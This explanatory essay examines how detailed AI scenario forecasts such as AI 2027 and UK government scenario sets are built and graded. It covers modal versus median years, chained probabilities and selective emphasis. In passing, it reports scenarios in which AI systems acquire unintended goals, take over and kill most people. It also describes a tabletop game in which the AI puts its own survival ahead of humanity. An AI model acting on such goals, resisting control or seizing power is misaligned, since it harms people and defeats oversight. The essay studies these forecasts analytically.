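# Evaluating Detailed AI Scenario Forecasts and the Effects of Selective Emphasis

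## What is a detailed AI scenario forecast, and what does it claim?

A scenario is a connected account of how events could unfold, with or without a claim about how likely it is. In writing about artificial intelligence, the word often means a dated story in which companies train systems, governments react, and things turn out well or badly a few years later. A scenario forecast is such a story offered as its authors' best guess about what will happen. A widely read example is *AI 2027* (2025), written for the AI Futures Project. Its lead author is Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and his co-authors are Scott Alexander, Thomas Larsen, Eli Lifland and Romeo Dean.

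In the scenario, AI agents improve at coding through 2025 and 2026 and start to speed up AI research. In early 2027 the leading American company, called OpenBrain to avoid singling out a real firm, fully automates coding. By December it has superintelligence, meaning AI much better than the best human at every cognitive task. Along the way, the systems acquire goals that the company did not intend. The story then splits into two endings. In the "race" ending, OpenBrain continues, and in 2030 its AIs kill almost everyone. In the "slowdown" ending, it changes course in time, and things turn out largely well.

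### One passage taken apart

The entry for February 2027 contains many specific claims in a few paragraphs. OpenBrain presents its newest model, Agent-2, to American officials. Chinese leaders recognize its value and order its theft. Early one morning, a monitoring program flags an unusual data transfer. The company's leaders tell the White House, and the signs point to a foreign state. A side note explains that about 25 servers each leak about 4% of the model's weights (the learned numbers that make up the model), and that the operation takes less than two hours. China, which had been falling behind, now has Agent-2, and both sides sense that the race is closer.

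Some of this is incidental detail, such as the hour of the morning and the number of servers, which could change without affecting the high-level claim. A high-level claim is a general statement that a scenario supports and that could be true even if most of the scenario's details are false. For example, the authors conclude from their scenario that an international race toward superintelligence will lead to cutting corners on safety. Moving the theft to June or spreading it over ten servers would not affect that claim.

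Other events in the scenario are necessary steps, meaning that a given high-level claim would fail without them. For the claim about cutting corners, a rival has to come close enough to OpenBrain to frighten it, and the people making decisions have to know. The early-morning alarm helps meet the second condition, even though it reads like a detail added for drama, because an unnoticed theft would put no pressure on Washington until the news arrived some other way.

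Whether the theft is necessary or incidental depends on the claim being assessed. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland explained that China was well behind before it stole the weights and that the race was closer afterwards. If China could have closed the gap through its own research, the theft would be incidental to the claim about cutting corners. But it is necessary to the narrower claim that stolen weights will erase much of the United States' lead. *AI 2027* also claims that no American AI project is on track to be secure against state thieves by 2027, which could be true even if no state ever attempts a theft. Anyone who wants to grade a scenario therefore has to write down the claim first.

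What the authors keep when they summarise is a rough guide to which claims they care about, though people also keep what is memorable. *Introducing AI 2027*, a post on Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, includes the coding agents that speed up research, superintelligence by early 2028, the government bringing AI companies under its influence, the theft, the arms race, and an economy mostly automated by about 2029. It leaves out the servers and the early morning.

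### Three kinds of scenario

Kokotajlo and his co-authors call their scenario their best guess. They say their goal is predictive accuracy and that the scenario is not a recommendation. They also write that it depicts one of many possible futures, and they concede in the foreword to the PDF edition that "much of this is guesswork".

Lifland's account to AXRP partly reconciles these statements. He said the team wanted the story to be as plausible as possible at that level of detail. They tried to write what they thought most likely on the largest matters (timing, misaligned AI and government involvement), but filled in smaller details they knew were improbable. For instance, they had to give the AIs a particular set of goals, and Lifland recalled giving the set they chose a probability of perhaps 10% or 20%.

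"Best guess" also doesn't mean the most likely event at every step. Lifland gave the example of something very strange that has a 3% chance of happening each month. A writer who always picks the more likely option will never include it, yet the chance that it happens at least once in three years is 1 − 0.97³⁶, or about two in three. A scenario built only from each month's most likely outcome would therefore be unlikely to happen as written.

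Unlike the rest of the scenario, the slowdown ending is a forecast conditional on something the authors did not expect to happen. They thought the race ending was more likely and wrote the slowdown ending partly to show what success would look like. Lifland agreed with his interviewer that humanity gets luckier in this ending than it should.

It is fair to judge a scenario forecast on whether its high-level claims come true roughly on schedule and whether the figures it commits to are close. Incidental details should count for little, whether they turn out wrong or happen to be right. *AI 2027* itself says that concrete predictions make it possible to evaluate, years later, who was right.

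An exploratory scenario set makes a much weaker claim. It presents several contrasting scenarios for testing plans, without putting any forward as the expected future. The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), written for British policymakers, offers five. They range from "Slow Burn", where progress slows and AI disrupts less than expected, to "Take-Off", where AI outperforms experts at virtually all cognitive tasks and misaligned systems pose severe risks. The Office built them by combining six uncertainties, including capability, security and labour displacement. It states that the scenarios are not predictions and that their likelihood is outside the scope of the work. The scenarios assume no policy response from the UK government, so that departments can test their own policies against each one.

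This set is better judged by whether each scenario is internally consistent and whether the five differ enough to expose a weak plan. It fails if something important happens that none of the five would have prepared a reader for, but not simply because "Slow Burn" did not happen. The document also contains forecasts, which anyone can grade as such. Among its key findings, the Office states that AI capabilities will continue to increase and that it expects the frontier AI market to stay highly concentrated toward 2030.

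A prescriptive scenario shows what its authors think should happen. In the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, subtitled "Plan A", the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a reckless race, and superintelligence is delayed from around 2030 to 2040. The AI Futures Project calls the scenario "primarily a recommendation, not a prediction", though its launch post adds that the plan is plausible enough to aim for. It does, however, predict what would happen if governments adopted the plan. A critic can therefore examine both whether governments could really do this and whether the predicted effects would follow if they did. If 2029 passes with no agreement, that won't refute the advice or the predicted effects, but the effects will remain untested and readers will have to judge them by argument. The happy ending of a prescriptive scenario is no evidence that a happy ending is likely, since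 the authors chose it as a goal.

Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) advise planners to treat forecasts as tools for structuring scenarios. Language models drafted the text of their RAND Corporation report, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, and human researchers checked and revised it. They point out that defence planners prepare for a crisis over Taiwan without first agreeing on its odds; they pick contingencies that are plausible and consequential and that require preparation. It seems sensible for an official to use *AI 2027* this way, as one exploratory scenario among several. But *AI 2027* should still be judged on the stronger claim it makes, and an official with a limited budget will still want some idea of the odds.

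### From RAND and Shell to dated stories about AI

Leo Rosten, a humourist and screenwriter who also worked for RAND, took the word "scenario" from Hollywood, where it was a slightly outdated term for the outline of a proposed film, and applied it to his colleagues' projections, according to *Scenarios, cinema, and the horizon of dreams* (2024). Herman Kahn is the person most associated with the method. According to the encyclopedia article *Scenario planning*, Kahn described the future at RAND in the 1950s in stories written as if by people living in it, then developed the work further at the Hudson Institute, which he founded in 1961. His best-known subject was nuclear war, and his two famous books on it date from 1960 and 1962, according to INFORMS's *Herman Kahn at RAND*.

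A scenario in Kahn's sense was a sequence of events, but not necessarily the most likely one. The Hudson Institute's *The Use of Scenarios* calls plausibility a great virtue but advises analysts not to confine themselves to the most probable situations, because history keeps producing sequences that most observers would have dismissed beforehand.

Corporate planners then began using scenarios to describe alternative future states, regardless of the steps that led there, whereas Kahn had traced steps from the present. Millett (2014), in *Should Probabilities Be Used with Scenerios*, credits this change to Ian Wilson at General Electric and Pierre Wack at Royal Dutch Shell. Wilson's team wrote four scenarios for the American consumer market of 1980 and assigned them intuitive probabilities, while Wack's team wrote two for international oil to the year 2000 without probabilities. Wack (1985),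 in *Scenarios*, explained that planners needed this method because forecasts had worked reasonably well in the stable 1950s and 1960s, but since the early 1970s their errors had become more frequent and sometimes enormous. The British government's five pictures of 2030 also describe alternative future states and, like Shell's scenarios, have no probabilities attached.

In August 2021 Kokotajlo returned to the older form with "What 2026 Looks Like", which described the coming years of AI as a single path. It appeared more than a year before ChatGPT. He and his later co-authors say it got many things wrong but was still surprisingly successful. *AI 2027* followed in April 2025, with more authors, a longer story and far more numbers. Unlike Kahn's scenarios, both stories aimed to be right. Kahn's scenarios could succeed by being instructive, and Shell's by differing from one another. A single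 dated path offered as a best guess is held to a harder standard, even though it includes hundreds of details that nobody could know.

### The most likely year and the median year

The most noticeable of those details is the year in the title, which many people took as a prediction that artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do the full range of human cognitive work) would arrive in 2027. In a note added to the web page in November 2025, the authors said that 2027 had been their modal (most likely) year at publication and that their medians were somewhat later.

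The modal year is the single most likely year for an event. The median year is the year by which the event has a 50% chance of having happened. The two differ when a distribution is lopsided, and this one is lopsided because AGI cannot arrive earlier than today but could take decades. The two forecasters below are invented.

| Year | A: chance in that year | A: chance by year's end | B: chance in that year | B: chance by year's end |
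|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 2% | 2% | 1% | 1% |
| 2026 | 12% | 14% | 6% | 7% |
| 2027 | 22% | 36% | 12% | 19% |
| 2028 | 17% | 53% | 11% | 30% |
| 2029 | 12% | 65% | 10% | 40% |
| 2030 | 8% | 73% | 8% | 48% |
| 2031 | 6% | 79% | 7% | 55% |
| 2032 | 4% | 83% | 5% | 60% |
| Later, spread thinly, or never | 17% | 100% | 40% | 100% |

Both would name 2027 as the most likely year, but A's median is 2028 and B's is 2031, because B puts much more probability on the distant future. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* gives the same medians for AGI as of April 2025, with Kokotajlo at 2028 and Lifland at 2031. The yearly percentages used here do not come from their forecasts.

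In the table, A puts the odds that AGI will come after 2027 at nearly two to one, and B puts them at more than four to one. If either wrote a story around the modal year, they would expect real events to unfold more slowly than the story. This makes grading awkward, because if AGI fails to appear in 2027, that will count only weakly against A and hardly at all against B.

Confusing the mode with the median also distorts how much forecasters appear to have changed their minds. Kokotajlo's median moved from 2028 at publication to December 2030 in January 2026, a change of about two and a half years if "2028" means the middle of that year. Several newspapers instead compared the old modal year with newer figures based on medians, which makes the change look about a year larger. The AI Futures Project calls the comparison wrong but admits that it had not reported its old medians very prominently.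 The scenario's title also added to the confusion. Lifland told AXRP that the story's timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median when the team began writing, and that moving it later would have taken a lot of work.

### What can anyone grade, and what does selection do to the reader?

People have asked how to grade scenarios for almost as long as they have written them. In *Toward the Year 2000*, a 1967 issue of the journal *Daedalus*, Fred Iklé's essay on whether anyone can evaluate social predictions directly follows Kahn and Anthony Wiener's "Framework for Speculation." An AI scenario that assigns dates to events is hard to grade because most of its details will be wrong, its authors expected events to miss its headline date, and one of its endings depends on something they thought unlikely. A grader has to find the remaining claims that could turn out true or false and decide how much each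 result should count.

A scenario can also mislead through selective emphasis, even if every event in it comes true. Authors cannot include everything, and selective emphasis means describing some developments at length and others briefly or not at all, so that true or plausible statements leave a misleading overall impression. Scenarios that don't assign probabilities can still have this problem. Brookings' *The rise of the futurists* describes a switch from asking how likely outcomes are to asking what is possible and how much it would matter, and warns that this approach avoids some errors but is still open to many biases.

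The earlier *AI 2030 Scenarios Report*, which the British Government Office for Science drafted for the AI Safety Summit of November 2023, states that it deliberately left out any scenario that was largely benign or favourable. A reader who missed that statement might conclude from its five scenarios that favourable futures are rare. *AI 2027* could mislead in the other direction. Lifland said the team wrote two endings because they worried that a single one would make them look more confident than they were. A reader who sees a catastrophe and a rescue side by side may think the two are equally likely, which the team did not believe.

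## How are detailed AI scenarios written?

Some authors start from the present and write forward, one period at a time. Others pick a few large uncertainties and write a story for each combination that interests them. In a newer approach, the author starts from a policy and tries to write a believable story in which it works. All of them leave out far more than they include, but they do so at different stages, and readers can spot some omissions more easily than others.

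### Writing forward from the present

Kokotajlo wrote his 2021 scenario by forward simulation. He described what he expected to happen next, treated that as the new present, and continued from there. He had meant to continue to AGI and beyond. In the podcast episode *2027 Intelligence Explosion*, he recalled that when the story reached 2027, AI was starting to automate AI research, and there was so much uncertainty that he deleted the last chapter and published the rest.

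Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote *AI 2027* one period at a time, starting with the period up to mid-2025 and continuing until they reached an ending. They then scrapped the draft and repeated the process.

An author working this way first has to choose which trends to continue. For 2025 and 2026, the team mostly extended straight lines for computing power, algorithmic improvements and benchmark scores. They also had to choose which companies to include and how far apart to place them. Their story has one dominant American company, OpenBrain, with its competitors three to nine months behind, and one main Chinese rival, DeepCent. AI Futures Project's later *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) gives OpenBrain two strong American competitors only a month behind, because that looked closer to the real situation at the start of 2026. The change has large consequences, because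 a company can stop and check its systems much more easily when its rivals are several months behind than when two of them are a month behind.

Within each period, the author then decides what every actor does. In the middle of 2026, Chinese leaders consider whether to steal Agent-1 now or wait for a better model, since they may get only one chance. In February 2027, a memo offers the American president options that range from business as usual to nationalizing OpenBrain, and he puts off any major action. A careful reader can see the rejected options in the text, but the story follows only the chosen one, and the events of every later month build on it.

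Redrafting lets authors fix an early period when a later one shows that it made no sense, but it also lets them steer the story toward a chosen ending. Kokotajlo and his co-authors say they weren't aiming for any particular ending, though outsiders can't easily check this. They finished the race ending first, then branched off a slowdown ending from roughly the same premises and took it through several versions. They wanted the slowdown ending to be hopeful, so they had to find a point in the story where events could plausibly take a better turn.

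The numbers come partly from supplements, which are separate research papers on questions such as when AI will automate coding, how fast progress will go after that, and what goals the systems will have. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, supplied independent forecasts for some of this work. Both the supplements and the story use the AI R&D progress multiplier. A multiplier of 1.5 means a company makes as much algorithmic progress in one week with AI as it would in a week and a half without it. In the story, OpenBrain has a multiplier of 1.5 in early 2026 and 3 in January 2027. Later, its Agent-4 model makes research 50 times as fast, so OpenBrain makes nearly as much algorithmic progress in a week as it would have made in a year at the old rate.

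In a box in their text, Kokotajlo and colleagues explain that their forecast is much better grounded through 2026 than afterwards. During 2027, the story's AIs go from doing most of a research engineer's job to surpassing all humans at all tasks. This pace is roughly the team's median guess, and they think it could plausibly be up to about five times slower or faster. A change that takes twelve months in the story might therefore take as long as five years or as little as ten weeks. The monthly headings don't show that range, so a reader who skips the box will miss it.

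Evidence presented with a scenario may have been added after the story was written. A reader asked about the curve that the team had drawn through a chart from METR, a group that measures the length of tasks AI systems can complete. The team replied that they had formed their views on timelines and mostly finished writing before METR published the chart. The chart may still support the forecast, even though the forecast wasn't based on it.

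More than 100 people commented on drafts, including dozens of experts in AI governance and dozens in technical work. Reviewers can catch errors and challenge assumptions, but the authors decide whom to ask and which objections to accept. A long list of reviewers doesn't mean the reviewers agreed with the result.

### What a tabletop exercise can add

The team also drew on about 25 tabletop exercises. In a tabletop exercise, people play the main actors in a crisis, decide what those actors do, and deal with the consequences as a facilitator advances the story. The AI Futures Project's *About Us* page describes a four-hour version for 8 to 14 people. It starts in April 2027 of the scenario, when an American company has just built a superhuman coder and China has stolen the weights. The project starts the exercise there because it considers this the last moment in the story that feels anywhere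 close to a robust prediction.

In *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*, Steven Adler described playing one of these games. There were about a dozen players, including a president, a chief of staff and one man who represented the entire AI safety community. Each half-hour round stood for a few months. Adler played the AI and rolled dice to determine its values, which made it put its own survival ahead of what was right for humanity. AI capabilities advanced at the speed set out in *AI 2027*, whatever the players did with them.

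Most of these games end with superintelligence. The AI follows human intentions in some games but not in others. Cyberattacks happen in every game, China invades Taiwan in some, and a few end in a world war.

A role-playing exercise is useful for exposing moves that a lone author would overlook. An author may want the Chinese government to wait while the United States pulls ahead, but a person playing that government will look for a better option. If several groups independently find the same way out of an agreement, the author should probably account for it in the scenario.

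The games cannot show how likely the outcomes are in the real world. If the AI turns out misaligned in half of them, that mostly reflects the table the designers wrote for the dice. They also cannot test anything the designers fixed beforehand. China already has the weights at the start, so even a hundred games would not show whether China will steal them. Adler also pointed out that he was not a superintelligence, and that one would probably come up with better plans than any of his.

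The most detailed account of such games, *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024), describes a different game, *Intelligence Rising*. It draws on 43 games and almost 200 hours of play. Four teams represent two states and two technology companies. On each turn, a team writes up to two policy actions in its own words and divides its research effort among branches of a predefined "technology tree", which lists what each advance makes possible. Teams commit to their choices without seeing the others', and can keep some of their own secret. The facilitator then decides all the outcomes at once, using dice and scores for money and for military, cyber and diplomatic power.

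This gives the facilitator a great deal of influence. Gruetzemacher and his colleagues acknowledge that facilitators settled important questions differently, such as whether a government could nationalize a company or how safe an advanced system was. The three facilitators had also designed the game and written the paper, and they filled in the standard record form for only 17 of the 43 games. They made AI progress faster than their own median estimates so that players would take rapid progress seriously. Real progress later turned out closer to the game's pace than to those estimates, but the designers had chosen that pace for its effect on players, not as a forecast.

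The scenarios also depend on who plays. Most players came from circles already interested in AI risk. In almost every game at least one actor took up the cause of AI safety, and the facilitators admit that this could reflect the players' own leanings. Players also resisted the idea that a single company could become rich enough to "capture the future". The facilitators weren't sure whether this was sound judgment or a failure of imagination. If it was a failure of imagination, games will tend to produce too few futures that seem strange to their players.

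Designers can also run the same scenario with different groups of people. RAND's *Infinite Potential* reports on six runs of a scenario called "Two Moonshots", in which participants played senior American national security officials. They first hear that the Chinese Communist Party has decided on a $200 billion programme to reach AGI within 12 months. Then a leading American company says it has passed a threshold that it considers AGI, and asks for government support. Comparing the six groups' responses can show how people in those jobs might reason and where they disagree, but not how likely the scenario is.

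### Combining uncertainties

People who write exploratory scenario sets begin by listing the questions that matter most and are hardest to answer, which planners call critical uncertainties. They give each question a few possible answers, combine the answers, and write stories for some of the combinations.

The simplest version has two uncertainties with two answers each. Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI*, a set of five scenarios from a European think tank, presents its stories along two such lines: whether progress is fast or gradual, and whether a single actor dominates advanced AI or many compete. Four stories written for illustration could fill the grid like this:

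| | One dominant developer | Many competing developers |
|---|---|---|
| **Fast progress** | A company automates its own research and pulls away. The government has to decide whether to take it over. | Five companies automate research within weeks of each other. None will stop for safety tests unless the others do. |
| **Gradual progress** | AI improves slowly. One company buys its rivals and becomes the gateway to most office work. | Progress stalls. Cheap models run on laptops, and thousands of small firms adapt them to local needs. |

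The grid leaves out many possibilities, although having a story in every box makes it look complete. It has no box for two rival blocs with one developer each, or for progress that is gradual until 2029 and then very fast. It also doesn't address whether the systems do what their developers intend. Adding that question would double the number of stories to eight, because either answer is possible in every box.

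The grid also gives each story the same amount of space, however likely it is. Suppose, using invented figures, that fast progress has a 30% chance, and that one developer comes to dominate in 80% of the fast worlds but only 30% of the gradual ones. Fast progress with one dominant developer then has a probability of 0.3 × 0.8 = 24%, and fast progress with many developers has 6%. Gradual progress has a probability of 21% with one dominant developer and 49% with many. The most likely story is about eight times as probable as the least likely, but the table doesn't show this difference.

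As questions are added, the number of combinations quickly becomes unmanageable. Convergence Analysis, a research group that works on AI scenarios, puts the limit for reasoning through every combination at around four to six questions. It cites one study of European competition law with 486 combinations, and another study with 14 questions and more than 15 million combinations. Scenario writers commonly shorten the list through morphological analysis, in which they check which answers could plausibly occur together and discard combinations that contain an incompatible pair.

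The Government Office for Science used this method for its original set, which it wrote in 2023 and published in 2025. It started with five uncertainties and two extreme outcomes for each, which gives 32 combinations. It removed the implausible and incoherent ones, which left 13. Experts then voted for the five they considered most diverse and informative. The other eight had passed the same plausibility test, and the experts did not reject them for being unlikely.

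For the June 2026 update, the Office separated job losses from adoption, which made six uncertainties, and scored each from 1 to 5. It wrote scenarios for five of the 15,625 (5⁶) possible combinations of scores. Comparing these scenarios can help planners who assume that slow AI progress would mean a quiet decade. "Slow Burn" and "Open Frontier" both have the lowest score for capability, but in Slow Burn cyber defences generally keep up with attackers, while in Open Frontier powerful models are available to everyone and attackers generally outpace defenders.

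The Office added one scenario with entirely new themes, "Augmented Growth", to give a more balanced picture of risks and opportunities. In it, labour markets adapt, humans stay involved in most tasks and the economy booms. Balance is a reasonable aim for a set meant to test policies, but it means that including a pleasant scenario, like leaving one out of the earlier set, reflects an editorial decision and not how likely such a future is.

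Across all five scenarios, the Office generally assumed that more capable AI leads to wider adoption, though it acknowledges that very capable systems could meet legal, cultural or organizational resistance and displace fewer workers. The scenarios also leave out any UK policy response, so in each one the government does nothing new about AI through 2030, however many people lose their jobs. The Office notes that public distrust could be one of the most important influences on adoption, particularly if it leads governments to step in, but the scenarios don't cover that possibility.

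The Centre for Future Generations has described in unusual detail how it narrowed down the possible scenarios. Its staff began with 25 factors and kept nine, which they treated as yes-or-no questions. These included whether AI speeds up AI research at least threefold, whether there are powerful open-weight models (which anyone can download and run), and whether the American and Chinese governments are in an escalating race. Nine such questions give 2⁹ = 512 combinations of answers. The staff discarded those they found inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant, and grouped the rest into about ten storylines.

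They did much of this by ruling out pairs of answers. For example, they considered an arms race without automated AI research unrealistic. If applied throughout, that rule eliminates 128 of the 512 combinations. The rule is open to dispute, because governments may race when they expect a technology, even if they don't have it yet. RAND's exercise, for instance, opens with a Chinese crash programme to build AGI.

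The staff also left out futures in which powerful open-weight models exist without large-scale misuse, "not because it is unlikely" but because misuse matters more to policymakers and they wanted to keep the number of scenarios manageable. This exclusion covers 128 combinations, 32 of which the arms-race rule had already eliminated. Together, the two decisions removed 224 combinations, or 44% of the total, before the narrative writing began.

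After choosing the storylines, the Centre's staff drafted each one year by year, so they too simulated forward. Every scenario splits into two endings. In "Plateau", after a slow start, a leading company makes a last enormous training run in 2027, and its result determines the ending. If the run disappoints, investors flee, and useful, cheap AI spreads through daily life. If it succeeds, a competitor releases a similar model openly, and hackers strip out its safeguards.

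Twenty outside experts reviewed the drafts. The staff had assumed that an arms race would lead to acute conflict, but after reviewers described a long standoff as an alternative, the staff wrote both scenarios. The reviewers included Kokotajlo and Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, and the Centre used that scenario's estimates of available computing power as an upper bound for some of its own. Similarities between the Centre's fast scenarios and *AI 2027* are therefore only weak confirmation of either.

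### Testing a policy by writing its success

In October 2025, AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* proposed using scenarios to find weaknesses in policies. The writer takes a policy proposal and tries to write a plausible story in which it makes the world better. At each point, the writer asks what happens next and whether the world is "in equilibrium", meaning that every actor has already done whatever best serves its interests given what the others are doing. If the story only works because someone ignores an obvious opportunity, the writer has found a weak point in the proposal.

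One of the post's examples concerns liability, the idea that AI developers should pay for the harm their systems cause. In it, Congress passes a strict liability law in 2026 and events then unfold as in *AI 2027*. OpenBrain is using Agent-4 internally to speed up its research 50-fold and doesn't know whether it is aligned. DeepCent is two months behind. OpenBrain may lose control of Agent-4 if it keeps using it, but shutting it down would slow research drastically and let DeepCent take the lead.

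The author now has to write the next paragraph, where the law is supposed to help, and cannot do so plausibly. The law may have prevented some risky public releases earlier. But Agent-4 is not on sale, so there are no customers who could sue, and a company that fears losing to China is unlikely to stop because of a future lawsuit. If Agent-4 does take over, there may be no court left to award damages.

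The liability example shows only that the law would not solve a close race with a misaligned AI. Someone who expects a slower race has little reason to drop the idea. The AI Futures Project concedes that liability could work well in a different scenario, such as one where the main danger is criminals misusing AI and the courts still function afterwards. It could also be useful as part of a larger package. For modest policies of that kind, the project recommends writing a scenario in which the policy does make a difference, then asking how likely that scenario is and how much the author had to change the expected course of events to get there.

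When a scenario stops being plausible, the author can sometimes fix it. While drafting a story in which the United States and China agree to pause, the project's writers realized that neither side could verify the other's compliance because much of the necessary technology did not exist. They added a crash programme to develop it earlier in the story and also changed their current policy priorities. The plan in *AI 2040* came out of this kind of testing.

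Passing is easier than it sounds because authors choose the conditions under which their own policy succeeds. The post says a plausible success story is necessary but not sufficient. It compares the story to the blueprint a builder submits with a bid, which a client should insist on seeing but wouldn't treat as enough to award the contract. The equilibrium test is also limited because leaders sometimes act from pride, ignorance or confusion, so a story in which everyone pursues their interests competently may be less realistic than one with blunders. The project allows for blunders but asks authors to give explicit reasons when an actor misses an opportunity.

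### One path or several

These methods treat probability differently. *AI 2027* gives ranges in its notes and supplements. The Centre for Future Generations and the Government Office for Science give no likelihoods. The Centre considered assigning them but decided against it because it wanted policymakers to think about each possibility and the decisions leading to it. Scenario scrutiny requires only a plausible story at first. People consider probability afterwards, when they argue about whether to expect the world in which the policy works.

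A common objection to *AI 2027* is that focusing on one scenario obscures other possible futures. Convergence Analysis argues that planners should prepare for several futures "rather than banking on a single predicted future". It points out that AI experts disagree widely, and that forecasters in a 2019 tournament on AI progress only narrowly beat chance. The AI Futures Project accepts much of this. It says that anchoring too heavily on one scenario is perhaps the biggest risk of writing one, and that policies should also work in many other plausible worlds. It adds that the story format makes it awkward to state probabilities, as in "then, with 38% probability, the United States nationalizes AGI".

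The case for writing detailed scenarios is that vague claims are easy to make and hard to argue with. Kokotajlo and his colleagues call their task impossible and compare it to predicting how a third world war in 2027 would go. They still think it is worth attempting, because writing a complete scenario made them notice questions and connections they had missed, and because it gives critics something definite to reject. They offered $100 for finding an error, at least $250 for changing their minds on an important forecast, and $2,500 for a high-quality alternative scenario.

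Some critics accepted the invitation to disagree. *Thoughts on AI 2027* (2025), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of superintelligence, goes through the story section by section and sometimes describes alternative scenarios. It predicts worse information security, less concern for safety and more rogue agents than the scenario does, as well as slightly slower progress, mostly because of bottlenecks. Critics could not have disagreed this specifically with a prediction that AI will be "transformative".

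This is a good argument for writing a single detailed path, but it doesn't justify planning around only one. Experiments could test whether people judge better after reading several scenarios. But a set of scenarios can also hide alternatives. Readers of *AI 2027* can see that it follows one course of events and can ask about others, while readers of five contrasting futures may assume that the set covers the possibilities. They would have to look in the methodology to learn that the Centre for Future Generations had set aside harmless open-weight models without judging them unlikely.

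## Can a scenario be wrong in its details and right in its main claims?

A scenario can be wrong in its details and right in its main claims, because a general claim can come true in ways the scenario doesn't describe. A scenario with a stolen model, an arms race and a named election winner can't be more probable than the claim that there will be an arms race. The gap between the two probabilities depends on how likely an arms race is to happen in other ways.

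### One path and several paths

The chance that a whole series of events happens is the chance of the first event, multiplied by the chance of the second given that the first has happened, and so on to the end. Statisticians call this the chain rule and write it with a vertical bar for "given":

P(A₁ and A₂ and … and Aₙ) = P(A₁) × P(A₂ | A₁) × … × P(Aₙ | A₁ and … and Aₙ₋₁)

Suppose a scenario has ten events, each with an 80% chance of happening once the earlier ones have happened. The chance that all ten happen is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. Although each event is more likely than not at its step, the scenario has about an 89% chance of getting at least one wrong.

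Suppose the claim is that competition will push a leading AI company to cut corners on safety. The ten-event story, with an 11% chance, is one way this could happen: a Chinese rival catches up by stealing the company's model. In a second story, with a 15% chance, the Chinese rival catches up through its own research. In a third, with a 20% chance, the pressure comes from an American competitor. If at most one of these stories can happen, together they give the claim a probability of 11% + 15% + 20% = 46%. The author could ensure this by defining each story by which rival first causes the company to skip a safety test. Without some such rule, two of the stories could happen together, and the sum would count those futures twice.

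If every story that leads to a claim depends on the same step, the claim cannot be more probable than that step. All three stories here require a rival close enough to frighten the leader. If the chance of such a rival is 50%, adding more stories that require one cannot raise the claim's probability above 50%.

An incidental detail, by contrast, makes the story less probable without affecting the main claim. *AI 2027* has Vice President Vance winning the 2028 election. Kokotajlo said in Sun's *forecasts vs. fiction (ft. daniel kokotajlo)*, a podcast interview, that his team had no confidence that Vance would even run and went with a best guess. If Vance had a 25% chance of winning, including his win would cut the story's probability to a quarter of what it was, but the claim about cutting corners would be just as likely as before.

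### Marcus's objection

In *The “AI 2027” Scenario*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argues that Kokotajlo and his co-authors describe one conceivable future, give no odds on the others, and rely on a chain of unlikely events. If AI agents that are great at research don't arrive by the end of 2025, every later event is delayed, and if any single step never happens, he writes, the whole scenario fails. To illustrate, he supposes that the story needs eight independent conditions and gives each a 5% chance, which he considers generous. The probability that all eight hold is then 0.05⁸, or about 4 in 100 billion.

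That figure is mostly a result of assigning 5% to each step. Eight steps at 50% each give a combined probability of 0.4%, and eight at 80% give 17%. Marcus assumes the steps are independent for simplicity, but that doesn't fit this story, in which better coding agents speed up the research that produces the next agents. His estimate is also for a very specific ending, in which domesticated human-like creatures have replaced people within a decade. The creatures are an incidental detail, and people could lose control of AI without them.

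His argument about timing is stronger. A late step delays everything that depends on it. MIRI's commentary, which largely agrees with the scenario about the dangers of AI, makes a similar point when it describes the story as unrealistically smooth. Tariffs on chips, a war over Taiwan or a criminal chief executive could each interrupt progress, and such shocks can slow it more than lucky breaks can speed it up. Adding one of these shocks would give the story some of the strangeness of real events but make it less likely to happen as written, because that particular shock probably won't occur.

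Marcus is also partly right about the missing odds. The supplements to *AI 2027* give probability distributions for when AI will reach superhuman coding, in an appendix he calls thoughtful. But he points out that the forecasters in it allow for dates beyond 2050, and that the ending also depends on the systems developing drives of their own and turning on people. Readers who want to know how likely the ending is have to estimate the odds of most of those later steps themselves.

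### Does one path stand for many?

Kokotajlo accepts that "the probability of literally this scenario happening is extremely small". He told Sun that each added claim lowers that probability, but that he expects broad similarities between the story and what happens. On this view, the scenario represents many similar futures that differ in their details.

In *Why did you pick this setup?*, on If Anyone Builds It, the website for their book on superintelligence, MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares write that when almost all pathways lead to the same endpoint, it can be predicted without knowing the path. They sketch three other ways their story of disaster could begin. In one, a breakthrough lets AI keep learning throughout its working life. In another, progress stalls for years until someone finds a better algorithm. In the third, capability builds up without a breakthrough until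 coordinated AIs could push humans aside.

The logic is sound if almost all pathways do lead to ruin, but writing more stories cannot establish that. A hundred stories that end in ruin, each with a one in two thousand chance, add up to only 5%. Someone with the opposite view could write a hundred stories that end well. Yudkowsky and Soares expect those stories to rely on AI that is unrealistically easy to align or unrealistically powerless, and they say their case depends on the book's arguments rather than the details of the story. Those arguments concern steps that many paths share, so the dispute should focus on them.

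Few detailed AI scenarios have been written so far. Kokotajlo said that his team's contest for alternative scenarios drew about 15 entries, mostly of very low quality. In one entry, the Pope gives a speech and the world moves to global governance.

### Multiplying too many stages

Yudkowsky also has a warning for people who argue as Marcus does. *Multiple stage fallacy*, an article that sets out his argument, begins with the statistician Nate Silver's August 2015 estimate that Donald Trump had a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination. Silver listed six stages and gave Trump at best a 50% chance of passing each, which multiplies to about 1.6%. By late March 2016, Trump had passed four of them. At 50% for each of the remaining two, his chance would have been 25%, but prediction markets put it at 75%.

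According to the article, 2% may have been a reasonable estimate in advance, but it was a mistake to think that a candidate who had already won four stages would still have only an even chance at the next. People find it hard to imagine being that surprised and revising everything else accordingly. They also overlook alternative routes. Trump, for example, won enough delegates to make Silver's sixth stage, a convention fight, unnecessary. And because people tend to choose middling probabilities, an author can make almost anything look impossible by dividing it into enough stages.

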